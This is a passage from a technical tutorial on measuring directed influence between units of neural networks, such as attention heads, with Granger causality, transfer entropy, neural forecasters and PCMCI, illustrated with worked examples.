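Trends need to be dealt with first because they can make units appear to influence each other when they don't. If the norms of two attention heads both drift upwards over a text, each head's past helps to predict the other by showing how far the drift has gone, whether or not either head affects the other. A sign of this problem is that the test finds links in both directions between most pairs of units, and these links disappear when token position is added to the regressions as a predictor. To remove a trend, a researcher can subtract a fitted line or the average trajectory over many prompts, or can difference the series by replacing each value with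 its change since the previous step. Differencing a series that had no trend can distort it. Independent noise, once differenced, has a correlation of −0.5 between successive values, and no finite number of lags fits it exactly. Other preprocessing should also be kept to what is necessary. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued for testing the original series without first filtering out each one's dependence on its own past.

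After removing trends, the researcher checks for stationarity. A series is weakly stationary if its mean, its variance and its correlation at each lag stay the same throughout. For a model that predicts all the units together from their last $m$ values, with coefficient matrices $A_1, \ldots, A_m$, *Attention-Dependent Modulation of Cortical Taste Circuits Revealed by Granger Causality* gives a condition that guarantees this:

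$$\det(I - A_1 z - \cdots - A_m z^m) \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } |z| \leq 1.$$

With one lag, this means every eigenvalue of $A_1$ must have absolute value below 1, so that disturbances die away. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.

A fitted model can satisfy this condition even if the influence it describes changed during the recording. If the coefficient from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.4 in the first half of a text and −0.4 in the second, a regression on the whole text will estimate it at about zero, and the test will probably miss the influence. Testing each half separately gives an expected $F$ of about 40 in both. Such changes are likely in a transformer because attention depends on content, and comparing coefficients from different stretches of text is an easy way to check for them. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) reviews methods that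 let the coefficients vary over time.

### Choosing the number of lags

Too many lags waste data and make the test less sensitive, while too few can make it miss a slow influence or indicate one that does not exist.

Suppose $Y$ depends only on its own value two steps back, $Y_t = 0.6Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, and $X$ copies $Y$'s previous value with added noise of variance 0.1. The only influence runs from $Y$ to $X$. In a test with one lag, $Y_{t-1}$ doesn't help predict $Y_t$, but $X_{t-1}$ does, because it is a noisy copy of $Y_{t-2}$. Adding $X$ cuts the residual variance from 1.56 to 1.03, a log ratio of 0.41. This spurious influence from $X$ to $Y$ is nearly three times as strong as the true influence in the worked example. It disappears with two lags, because both regressions then include $Y_{t-2}$.

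Researchers usually choose $m$ by minimizing a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients. For $p$ units and $n$ steps, the two most common are

$$\mathrm{AIC}(m) = \ln\det\Sigma_m + \frac{2mp^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC}(m) = \ln\det\Sigma_m + \frac{mp^2\ln n}{n},$$

where $\Sigma_m$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. The manual of the statistics package Stata recounts the standard theory. Minimizing BIC yields the true number of lags if there are enough data, while AIC can overestimate it however many there are. Ding and colleagues found that, with the very large samples common in neurobiology, AIC often kept falling over the whole reasonable range of $m$, and they suggested BIC.

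Following that advice can give the wrong result in a causal test on a few hundred steps. In the copying-unit example with 500 steps, adding a second lag lowers $\ln\det\Sigma$ by about 0.041 on average. This is more than the AIC penalty of 0.016 but less than the BIC penalty of 0.050, so using BIC will usually result in one lag and a false arrow. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) found a similar asymmetry in forecasting models, where too few lags could make confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) warns that choosing the wrong number of lags affects which variables appear relevant. Repeating the test with several more lags than the criterion suggests is a sensible check. If an arrow disappears as lags of the target are added, it probably reflected the target's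 own past.

### Pooling prompts

A single prompt may be too short to estimate anything, so researchers combine many. Joining them end to end is a mistake because it makes the last tokens of one prompt the "past" of the next. With 50 prompts of 10 tokens and three lags, there are 350 valid rows of data. Joining the prompts produces 497 rows, almost 30 per cent of which mix two unrelated texts. These rows typically make real influences between units look weaker, and they show up as unusually large residuals just after each join.

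Ding and colleagues instead compute the lagged covariances within each trial and average them over trials. With enough trials, each trial only has to be one step longer than the number of lags. The equivalent for a regression is to build the rows separately for each prompt and then stack them.

Even when prompts are stacked correctly, differences between them can make one unit's past appear to predict another. Suppose each prompt shifts two units by the same amount, which varies across prompts with variance 1, and each unit adds independent noise of variance 1. Neither unit influences the other, but in a one-lag test each unit's past helps to estimate the current prompt's shift. Adding the other unit's past lowers the residual variance from 1.5 to 1.33 in both directions, which gives a false log ratio of 0.118. Subtracting each unit's average over the prompt removes the shared shift, but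 because the average includes later tokens, it also makes previously independent values correlated. The correlation is −0.11 with 10 tokens and becomes negligible in longer prompts.

### Checking what is left over

If the lags are sufficient, the residuals should be white, meaning uncorrelated with earlier residuals. With 500 steps, correlations beyond about ±0.09 at a given lag are suspicious. The researcher should check the restricted regression as well as the full one. In the example of the copying unit, the residuals of the one-lag full regression look almost white, with a correlation of 0.04 at lag 2, because $X$ substitutes for the missing lag of $Y$. In the restricted regression the same correlation is 0.6, which shows that a lag of $Y$ is missing.

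The residuals of two units may also be correlated at the same step, which Ding and colleagues call instantaneous causality. Granger attributed such correlations largely to slow recording or missing variables. When token position is the time axis, they may also come from one layer influencing another at the same token.

The F-test's threshold also relies on the residuals being roughly normal, which is doubtful for sparse features that are zero at most tokens. In their macaque analysis, Ding and colleagues obtained a threshold by shuffling the order of the trials separately for each recording site and recomputing the result, 500 times. The equivalent for a language model is to pair $X$'s trace from one prompt with $Y$'s trace from another. But this also breaks any link that arises because both units respond to the same prompt, so a result that passes the test could still be caused by the shared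 prompt.

Testing on held-out data is more demanding. Ashley and colleagues argued that Granger tests should rely mainly on how well the models forecast data they were not fitted to. When they tested advertising and consumer spending this way, they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on spending, and they found some evidence that spending affects advertising. In a language model, the researcher can fit both regressions on some prompts and compare their errors on others. If an apparent influence came from overfitting, including the first unit's past should not improve predictions of the second unit on the new prompts.

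### The dispute over estimation and meaning

Even with carefully prepared data, the usual calculation may be inaccurate, and it may be unclear what the resulting number means. Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon raised both objections in PNAS in 2017, as Stokes had in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*. They criticized a version popular in neuroscience, which divides the log ratio among frequencies of oscillation.

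Their objection to the calculation was that it fits the restricted and full regressions separately. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2017) repeated the simulation behind this objection, in which unit 1 influences unit 2, unit 2 influences unit 3, and the units resonate at 40, 10 and 50 Hz. It confirmed that separate fits gave estimates that were strongly biased with the correct three lags and highly variable with 20. Stokes's thesis reports that separate fits can also produce negative values at some frequencies.

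The cause is visible in the worked example when $X$ has a memory of 0.8. The full regression still needs only one lag. But eliminating $X$ from the equations leaves

$$Y_t = 1.3\,Y_{t-1} - 0.4\,Y_{t-2} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \varepsilon_t - 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.4\,\eta_{t-1}.$$

Successive values of $u$ are correlated, so a restricted regression would need infinitely many lags of $Y$ to be exact. Using only a few lags biases the estimate, but adding more makes it noisier.

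The remedy is to fit only the full model and calculate the restricted variance from its coefficients. Here $u$ has variance 1.6976 and a covariance of −0.8 with its previous value, so the restricted variance $s$ is the larger solution of

$$s + \frac{0.64}{s} = 1.6976,$$

which is 1.132. The log ratio is 0.124, whereas a separate restricted regression with one lag would give 0.127. The discrepancy is tiny in this case, but it can be severe for units that oscillate strongly.

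Barnett and colleagues applied a single-fit method to 10,000 simulated recordings of Stokes and Purdon's three-unit system, each 500 steps long. The negative values and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared, leaving ordinary sampling error and a small upward bias. Faes and colleagues also obtained accurate estimates from a single fit. Stokes and Purdon accepted in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017) that using a single fit solved the problem. They also withdrew a mistaken statement about Barnett and Seth's software, which already used a single fit, but added that many analysts still used separate fits.

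This objection is therefore answered, and it never much affected the simple F-test. If $X$ adds nothing, the correct equation for $Y$ contains no $X$, so a restricted regression with the same number of lags is exact. The objection does affect older conditional results by frequency. Ding and colleagues calculated such results with a correction, the partition matrix, that Barnett and colleagues regard as incorrect, although the five-unit simulation still recovered the right connections.

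The objection about meaning was that the measure does not reflect how the receiving unit behaves. In another simulation, Stokes and Purdon changed the receiver's resonance from 10 to 30 to 50 Hz, and the Granger values stayed the same. In the original worked example, where $X$ has no memory, raising $Y$'s dependence on its own past from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the residual variances at 1.16 and 1, so the Granger value, their log ratio, is still 0.148. But an intervention that raises $X$ by 1 for a single step now raises $Y$ by a total of 4 over all later steps, compared with 0.8 before.

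The measure also depends on how much $X$ varies. Reducing the variance of $X$ from 1 to 0.01 while keeping the weight at 0.4 lowers the log ratio from 0.148 to 0.0016, even though setting $X$ to a given value still has the same effect.

Faes and colleagues reproduced the receiver result and called it "absolutely reasonable" for a measure of how much of the receiver's activity comes from the sender. They recommended reading the measure alongside the receiver's own spectrum. Barnett and colleagues replied that Granger causality measures directed information flow, not physical mechanism, which is the same distinction Friston and colleagues made. They added that, for normally distributed data, the log ratio is equivalent to transfer entropy, which requires no linear model. Stokes and Purdon accepted the distinction but doubted that investigators would maintain it in practice, because they want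 to explain what they observe and will tend to interpret the arrows as mechanisms.

The replies defended the meaning of the measure by narrowing what it is taken to show. The original objection still applies when the question is how strongly one unit influences another, because a larger Granger value need not mean a larger effect. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* compared Granger values with the known connections in simulated brain regions and concluded that the two often did not correspond.

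Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience*, thought the real difficulties were the assumptions of stationarity and linearity, outside influences, and the noise, sampling rates and averaging in brain recordings. A researcher studying an artificial network can avoid measurement noise almost entirely and record every step without averaging. The other three problems remain, and linearity is an especially poor assumption for a network whose neurons replace negative sums with zero.

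## Measuring influence that is not linear

A linear test can still detect one unit's influence on another when a neuron replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose $X$ is drawn independently at each step from a standard normal distribution, and $Y_t = \max(0, X_{t-1})$. The best straight line for predicting $Y_t$ from $X_{t-1}$ has slope 0.5 and explains about 73 per cent of the variance of $Y$. With two neurons, the test can fail completely. If one neuron receives $X$, another receives $-X$, and $Y$ adds their outputs, then $Y_t = |X_{t-1}|$. Because positive and negative values of $X$ raise $Y$ equally, the best line is flat and the Granger log ratio is zero, however long the recording.

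Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy, which can detect nonlinear influence because it compares whole probability distributions instead of the errors of linear predictions.

### Transfer entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid W)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $W$ is known. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is the further uncertainty that $X$'s past removes when $Y$'s past is already known:

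$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y^-) - H(Y_t \mid Y^-, X^-).$$

This difference is the conditional mutual information between $Y_t$ and $X^-$ given $Y^-$. It is zero exactly when the distribution of $Y_t$ given $Y^-$ stays the same after also conditioning on $X^-$, which is Granger's general definition of non-causality, without the linear regressions. If the researcher has also recorded $Z$, both terms are conditioned on its past too.

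Schreiber wanted to replace the mutual information between $Y$ now and $X$ one step earlier, a simpler measure that ignores $Y$'s own past. He simulated a row of units in which each influenced only the next. At one strength of influence, the units settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information was then 1 bit, because neighbouring units were perfectly correlated, but the transfer entropy was zero, because each unit's own past already determined its next value. At every strength he tried, the transfer entropy from each unit to the previous one was consistent with zero.

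For a normally distributed variable, entropy depends only on the variance. In natural units, or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), it is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{var}).$$

The difference between two such entropies is half the log ratio of the variances, so $T_{X \to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2} G_{X \to Y}$. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved this in general in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, including for units that output vectors and for tests that account for other recorded units.

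The earlier worked example confirms this if its random draws are normal. The residual variance of $Y$ was 1.16 without $X$'s past and 1 with it. The corresponding entropies are 1.493 and 1.419 nats. They differ by 0.074, which is half of 0.148, the log ratio of the two variances.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out that nonlinear versions of Granger causality therefore add nothing when the data are jointly normal, because the two linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy. The factor of two between Granger causality and transfer entropy can also hold for data that are far from normal. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction*, proved that it holds approximately for neurons that emit brief, rare pulses, recorded as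 zeros and ones. A sparse feature recorded as on or off is a similar signal, so transfer entropy may offer little advantage over Granger causality there.

Transfer entropy measures the strength of an influence no better than the log ratio does. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a reduction that correlation causes in both measures. In the worked example, suppose $X_{t-1}$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $Y_{t-1}$ because of a common driver. $Y$'s past would then predict most of $X$'s contribution, and the one-lag transfer entropy would fall from 0.074 to 0.015 nats. The weight from $X$ to $Y$ would still be 0.4, and setting $X$ to a given value would have the same effect as before.

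### Inputs that matter only together

Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair bits at every step, and let

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \;\mathrm{XOR}\; Z_{t-1}.$$

The exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network needs only two neurons to compute it, since $X \;\mathrm{XOR}\; Z = \max(0, X + Z) - 2\max(0, X + Z - 1)$.

Whether $X$ was 0 or 1, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on $Z$. $X$'s past therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty about $Y$, and the transfer entropy from $X$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. Once $Z$'s past is known, $X$'s past determines $Y$ completely, so the transfer entropy from $X$ given $Z$ is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. Flipping $X$ always flips $Y$, but a linear regression would find no effect even with both inputs included, because neither has any effect on $Y$ when averaged over the other.

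Researchers describe such cases by sorting the information that two inputs provide about a target. Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the standard equations. Write $R$ for the redundant part, $U_X$ and $U_Z$ for the unique parts and $S$ for the synergistic part. If $Y$'s own past is uninformative, as it is here, then

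$$T_{X \to Y} = R + U_X, \qquad T_{X \to Y \mid Z} = U_X + S.$$

Accounting for $Z$ removes the redundant information but adds the synergistic information. Three small systems show the effect, in bits.

| How $Y$ is computed | $R$ | $U_X$ | $S$ | $T$ from $X$ | $T$ from $X$ given $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies $X$, with $Z$ independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies $X$, with $Z$ always equal to $X$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
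| $X$ XOR $Z$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting $X$ to a different value changes $Y$ in all three systems, but a test on pairs of units alone misses the influence in the exclusive-or system, and a test that accounts for every other unit misses influence from a unit that has a duplicate.

The decomposition is harder to calculate in less extreme cases. There are only three equations for the four unknown parts, so a researcher has to define one part separately, and researchers disagree on which definition to use. A common choice sets $R$ to the smaller of the amounts of information that $X$ and $Z$ each give about $Y$ on their own. Riedl and Rosas note that this is standard for normally distributed variables but may be inappropriate elsewhere. For example, if $Y$ is the pair $(X, Z)$ and $X$ and $Z$ are independent bits, each input gives 1 bit about $Y$, so $R$ is 1 bit even though the inputs have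 no information in common. The number of parts also grows so quickly with the number of inputs that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more inputs.

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to time series. The method tracks two units from one step to the next and classifies information by how the units hold it before and after. There are four categories at each step, which give 16 parts. For example, information that only unit 1 held and only unit 2 holds next counts as transfer. The transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 is the sum of this part and three others, which are information that unit 1 held alone and both units hold next, and two kinds of information that were available only from the units together.

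Transfer entropy cannot detect the dependence in one of their examples. Two units take random binary values at each step, except that their sum stays either even or odd throughout. The past doesn't help predict either unit's next value alone, so every transfer entropy is zero, but it does determine whether the next two values will match. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, whose recordings of attention-head norms came up earlier, applied this decomposition to pairs of heads.

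### Information transfer and causal effect

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) argues that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. Its example is a unit that combines an input with its own previous value, $Y_t = X_{t-1} \;\mathrm{XOR}\; Y_{t-1}$. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, which suggests that $X$ sends $Y$ one bit at each step. But starting the calculation from $X$'s past instead of $Y$'s attributes the same bit to $Y$'s past. Neither past is informative without the other, so the bit cannot be attributed to $X$ alone. In a version with three units, transfer entropy is also zero for an input that does have an influence.

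Their conclusion is right about amounts of information. A transfer entropy of 1 bit does not mean that one bit travelled along the arrow, and the transfer entropies on the arrows into a unit can add up to more information than the unit contains. In the exclusive-or with $Z$, the two conditional values add up to 2 bits, while $Y$ holds only 1. But the 1 bit in each example correctly indicates that $X$ influences $Y$, since flipping $X$ flips $Y$.

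Systems with different wiring can produce identical recordings, which transfer entropy cannot tell apart. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two units that always hold opposite values and swap them at every step, so the recording runs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. Each unit could be copying the other's previous value, or inverting its own and ignoring the other unit. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases because each unit's own past predicts its future perfectly.

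An intervention distinguishes units that copy each other from units that each invert themselves. If the units copy each other and the state is (0, 1), setting the first unit to 1 changes the second unit's next value from 0 to 1. If each unit inverts itself, the second unit's next value is still 0. Ay and Polani use this idea to define information flow, which measures how much information a unit's value gives about the target when that value is set from outside and chosen other units are also held at set values. Information flow is 1 bit for the copying units and 0 for the inverting ones.

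Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour.

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the target's last 16 values | 0.080 |
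| The same, also given the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, given the target's last value and its other neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow, by intervention | 0.523 |

Much of the row repeats a pattern every four steps. A long history of a cell's own values predicts this pattern almost perfectly, so its neighbour adds almost no information, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. When the history is cut to one past value, it is no longer enough to identify the pattern, and transfer entropy comes very close to the causal measure.

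Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that a researcher who cannot intervene should account for exactly the past values that directly determine the target. This fits the earlier example, where one lag was too few because the unit depended on its own value two steps back. In a transformer reading a fixed text, a neuron's earlier activations never feed into its current one, so a researcher following this rule would leave them out and include the relevant lower-layer units. The formula from Mechanistic Validity described earlier comes close to doing this, so it may be a better guide to influence than Granger causality.

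Even with the right set of variables, transfer entropy can miss an influence if the recordings lack the cases that would reveal it. Lizier and Prokopenko borrow a philosopher's example in which a short circuit starts a fire when there is flammable material nearby. Transfer entropy cannot reveal this link unless some recording contains both the short circuit and the flammable material, with no other source of fire. The cellular automaton never produced some of the combinations needed to check for influence from two cells away, so Lizier and Prokopenko had to use its known rule.

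Researchers also disagree about which intervention-based measure to use. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that both transfer entropy and information flow violate reasonable requirements for a measure of causal strength, even in systems of three variables or fewer. It proposes disrupting a single connection and measuring how much the probabilities of the system's states change. Researchers can carry out any of these interventions in an artificial network.

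### Estimating transfer entropy from recordings

Calculating transfer entropy requires probabilities, which a researcher has to estimate from a limited number of steps.

The simplest method divides each unit's range into $b$ bins and counts how often each combination occurs. With one lag, the combinations involve three values ($Y_t$, $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$), so there are $b^3$ of them. Chance patterns in the counts bias the result upwards by roughly

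$$\frac{b(b-1)^2}{2n}$$

nats for $n$ steps. With four bins and 500 steps, the bias is 0.036, about half the true value of 0.074 in the worked example. With ten bins, it takes about 55,000 steps to reduce the bias to a tenth of the true value. Five lags of each unit would produce $10^{11}$ combinations, far more than any recording could fill. Using fewer bins lowers the bias but blurs the relationship. Schreiber recommended fixed bins only where data are easy to produce, and his own simulation with two bins used ten runs of 100,000 steps.

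Other methods avoid a fixed grid. Schreiber's alternative counts how many other steps had values within a distance $r$ of the current ones, and he applied it to runs of 10,000 steps. If $r$ is too small, there are too few neighbours to count, which is why his estimates for a sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates fell to zero at small $r$. Nearest-neighbour methods adapt the distance to the data. At each step, they find the distance to the $k$th most similar step, with $k$ often around four, and count how many steps fall within that distance when they ignore $X$'s past or $Y$'s present. The resolution is therefore finer where there are more data. A few thousand steps may be enough for a pair of units with one lag, but every extra lag or unit makes close neighbours rarer. Sparse features are a further problem because most of their values are exactly zero, which makes the distance to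 the nearest neighbours zero too.

The Gaussian method assumes normal data and computes transfer entropy from the residual variances. It needs no more data than a Granger test, so a few hundred steps can be enough for one pair, but it misses the same nonlinear influences. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Granger estimate has a known distribution when there is no influence, but they knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. A researcher using the other methods therefore usually needs the shuffled data described earlier to judge significance.

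A neural network's activations may have no random component, which creates a problem for transfer entropy that more data cannot solve. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, proved that if $X$ and $Y$ vary continuously and their current values determine $Y$'s next value exactly, the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is typically either zero or infinite. For example, it is infinite for $Y_t = |X_{t-1}|$. In such cases, estimates from real recordings are finite only because the data and the resolution are limited. Unrecorded units that also affect $Y$ act as noise and can make the true value finite, so recording more of the network may make the problem worse.

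Adding artificial noise also gives a finite answer, but in one family of examples Bian and Bollt found that the answer depended only on the size of the noise. They recommend dividing the values into bins instead. For a rule that multiplies a uniformly distributed number between 0 and 1 by $d$ and keeps the fractional part, the information between input and output with 300 bins is $\ln 300 - \ln d$. This is 5.0 nats for $d = 2$ and 3.4 for $d = 10$, so it is correctly lower for the second rule, which loses more detail. Doubling the number of bins would add 0.7 nats to both, so comparisons are meaningful only when the number of bins is the same.

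Between 2017 and 2024, several projects measured transfer entropy between the layers of artificial networks during training. They used the results to adjust the training process, mainly so that the networks would learn faster, rather than to map which parts of a trained network influence which others.

### Training a network to make the predictions

Another way to drop the assumption of linearity is to keep Granger's comparison of prediction errors but replace the regressions with a neural network. This is neural Granger causality. In the version by Alex Tank and colleagues, which Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, describe, a separate network learns to forecast each series from the past of all of them. Training minimizes

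$$\sum_t \big(Y_t - g(\text{past})\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W_j \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the forecasting network and $W_j$ contains all the weights that lead from series $j$ into its first layer. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes each group of weights towards zero unless the series improves the forecast enough to justify keeping it. The series whose weights survive are the Granger causes of $Y$.

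Sultan and Ombao trained one network to forecast all the series together, without this penalty. To test whether $X$ Granger-causes $Y$, they blanked out $X$'s past and checked whether the forecasts of $Y$ got worse. They repeated the forecasts many times, randomly switching off different hidden neurons each time, which gave a range of errors to compare.

One of their simulation studies used three series of 1,000 steps, with influences that depended on the absolute value of the source. They scored the method by how reliably it ranked real links above absent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average score was 1.00 when one series drove the other two, 1.00 when two drove the third, and 0.88 when the influence passed along a chain. The chain scores varied considerably across the three datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

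Blanking out an input measures how much worse the forecaster predicts without it, which corresponds to the input's unique plus synergistic information. The method can therefore detect an exclusive-or if the network has learned it, but it may miss an input that has a duplicate.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, used a transformer as the forecaster and measured how sensitive each prediction was to each past value. They prove that, under certain assumptions, series $j$ directly influences series $i$ after $\ell$ steps exactly when

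$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid \text{past})}{\partial X_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

In words, a small change in the earlier value must sometimes change the predicted distribution of the later one. In practice, they approximated this sensitivity by tracing each prediction back through the trained transformer, and kept the few strongest inputs for each series. On simulated data, this method generally matched or beat established ones, especially when influences were nonlinear or had long lags. Simpler methods needed less data in linear cases. The transformer's attention weights indicated the links poorly unless it had only one layer.

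The proof assumes that no hidden common driver creates false links, that no influence acts within a single time step, and that the forecaster's window covers every lag. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every real influence leaves a statistical dependence in the data. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables rose.

Despite its title, the paper uses the transformer to find links between the series it forecasts, not between the transformer's own heads or neurons. Sultan and Ombao use their network the same way. To study a language model with this method, a researcher would record the model's activations and train a second network to forecast them. A link from one head to another would mean that the forecasting network uses the first head's past activations to predict the second head's future ones. If token position were the time axis, this setup would violate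 the assumption that nothing acts within a time step, because lower layers influence higher ones at the same token.

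## From pairs to a graph of many units

As in the five-unit simulation by Ding and colleagues, a test on two units can mistake an influence that passes through a third for a direct one. Suppose three units of a recurrent network form a chain from $X$ to $Z$ to $Y$:

$$X_t = 0.8X_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad Z_t = 0.6X_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad Y_t = 0.6Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The noise terms are independent, with variances 0.36, 0.64 and 0.64, so every unit has variance 1. No weight leads from $X$ to $Y$, but a Granger test on $X$ and $Y$ alone, with two lags, gives a log ratio of 0.12, not far below the 0.148 for the direct influence in the earlier worked example.

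Conditioning on $Z$ removes the false arrow. The partial correlation of two variables given a third is the correlation between what is left of each after regressing it on the third. For $X_{t-2}$ and $Y_t$ given $Z_{t-1}$, it is

$$\frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{ZY}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{ZY}^2)}} = \frac{0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.64} = 0.$$

Pairwise tests can be extended to many units by conditioning each test on the whole past of all the other units, but this makes real links hard to detect. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, illustrated the problem with 468 months of climate data. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures over British Columbia about two months later. When they added an artificial series driven by the Pacific temperatures, a test that conditioned on everything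 found the link in only 53 per cent of simulated repetitions. Adding six more series, unrelated to either temperature, reduced this to 40 per cent. If the first added series was instead independent of the Pacific, the rate was 85 per cent. Most of the loss in detection therefore came from conditioning on a series that duplicated part of the cause.

### PCMCI on three units

The PCMCI method searches for each unit's parents and then conditions only on those. The search is a fast variant of the PC algorithm, which is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

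With a maximum lag of 2, $Y_t$ has six candidate parents. PCMCI first drops every candidate that isn't significantly correlated with $Y_t$. It then tests each remaining candidate conditional on the strongest other candidate, then on the two strongest others, and so on until no other candidates are left to condition on. The true values for the chain are below.

| Candidate | Correlation with $Y_t$ | Given the strongest other candidate |
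|---|---|---|
| $Z_{t-1}$ | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| $X_{t-2}$ | 0.36 | 0 |
| $X_{t-1}$ | 0.29 | 0 |
| $Z_{t-2}$ | 0.17 | 0 |
| $Y_{t-1}$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| $Y_{t-2}$ | 0.08 | 0 |

The threshold at this stage is loose, often 20 per cent, because missing a parent can create false arrows later, while an extra condition only reduces sensitivity somewhat. With 500 steps, all six candidates usually pass the first round. In the second round, conditioning on $Z_{t-1}$ removes the links to the other five, although in real data about one of the five would remain by chance. The same procedure finds that $X_{t-1}$ is the only parent of both $X_t$ and $Z_t$.

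PCMCI then tests every pair again at every lag, including the pairs it dropped. This is the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test, which conditions on the parents of both ends of the link:

$$X_{t-2} \perp\!\!\!\perp Y_t \mid Z_{t-1},\, X_{t-3}.$$

The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of". Here $Z_{t-1}$ is the parent of $Y_t$, and $X_{t-3}$ is the parent of $X_{t-2}$. The partial correlation is zero, so there is no arrow from $X$ to $Y$. Three of the 18 tests have nonzero true values: $X$ to itself (0.62), $X$ to $Z$ (0.41) and $Z$ to $Y$ (0.51), all at lag 1.

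Conditioning on the source's parents is unnecessary with unlimited data, but it guards against false positives when each unit's value depends strongly on its own past. If two independent units each keep 0.9 of their previous value, an ordinary correlation test at the 5 per cent level will falsely detect a link between them about half the time, because each step adds little new information. Conditioning on the parents of both source and target leaves only what is new at each step. When Runge and colleagues omitted the source's parents in simulations, the false positive rate rose above the chosen level.

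They also recommend using the MCI value to rank links by causal strength. In the chain, the weights from $X$ to $Z$ and from $Z$ to $Y$ are both 0.6, yet the MCI values are 0.41 and 0.51. The values differ because less of $X$'s variation is new at each step. The ranking matches the weights only when the units have similar amounts of noise, as in the researchers' strength experiments.

### Simultaneous links and hidden drivers

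PCMCI considers only influences that take at least one step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends it to simultaneous influences with a method called PCMCI+. PCMCI+ runs the same search for lagged parents, adds a link between every pair of units at the same step, and then tries to remove links by also conditioning on other units at that step.

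A unit's dependence on its own past can sometimes reveal the direction of a simultaneous link, which time order cannot do. Suppose $U$ and $V$ have a simultaneous link and $U_{t-1}$ influences $U_t$. If $U_t$ influences $V_t$, then $U_{t-1}$ helps predict $V_t$ even when $V$'s past is known, but stops helping once $U_t$ is also known. If $V_t$ influences $U_t$ instead, $U_{t-1}$ adds no information about $V_t$ until the test conditions on $U_t$. When there is no such pattern, PCMCI+ leaves the link undirected, and the researcher has to determine its direction from the architecture.

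Runge published a correction to PCMCI+ in October 2026. The original search could stop right after dropping candidates, without testing the remaining ones against the final set, so it sometimes kept unnecessary conditions. The error does not affect the proof that PCMCI+ recovers the right graph with unlimited data. In a rerun of the standard simulation with a 1 per cent threshold, 3.2 per cent of the graphs changed, with almost no effect on accuracy. Version 6.0 of Tigramite, the accompanying software, contains the corrected search.

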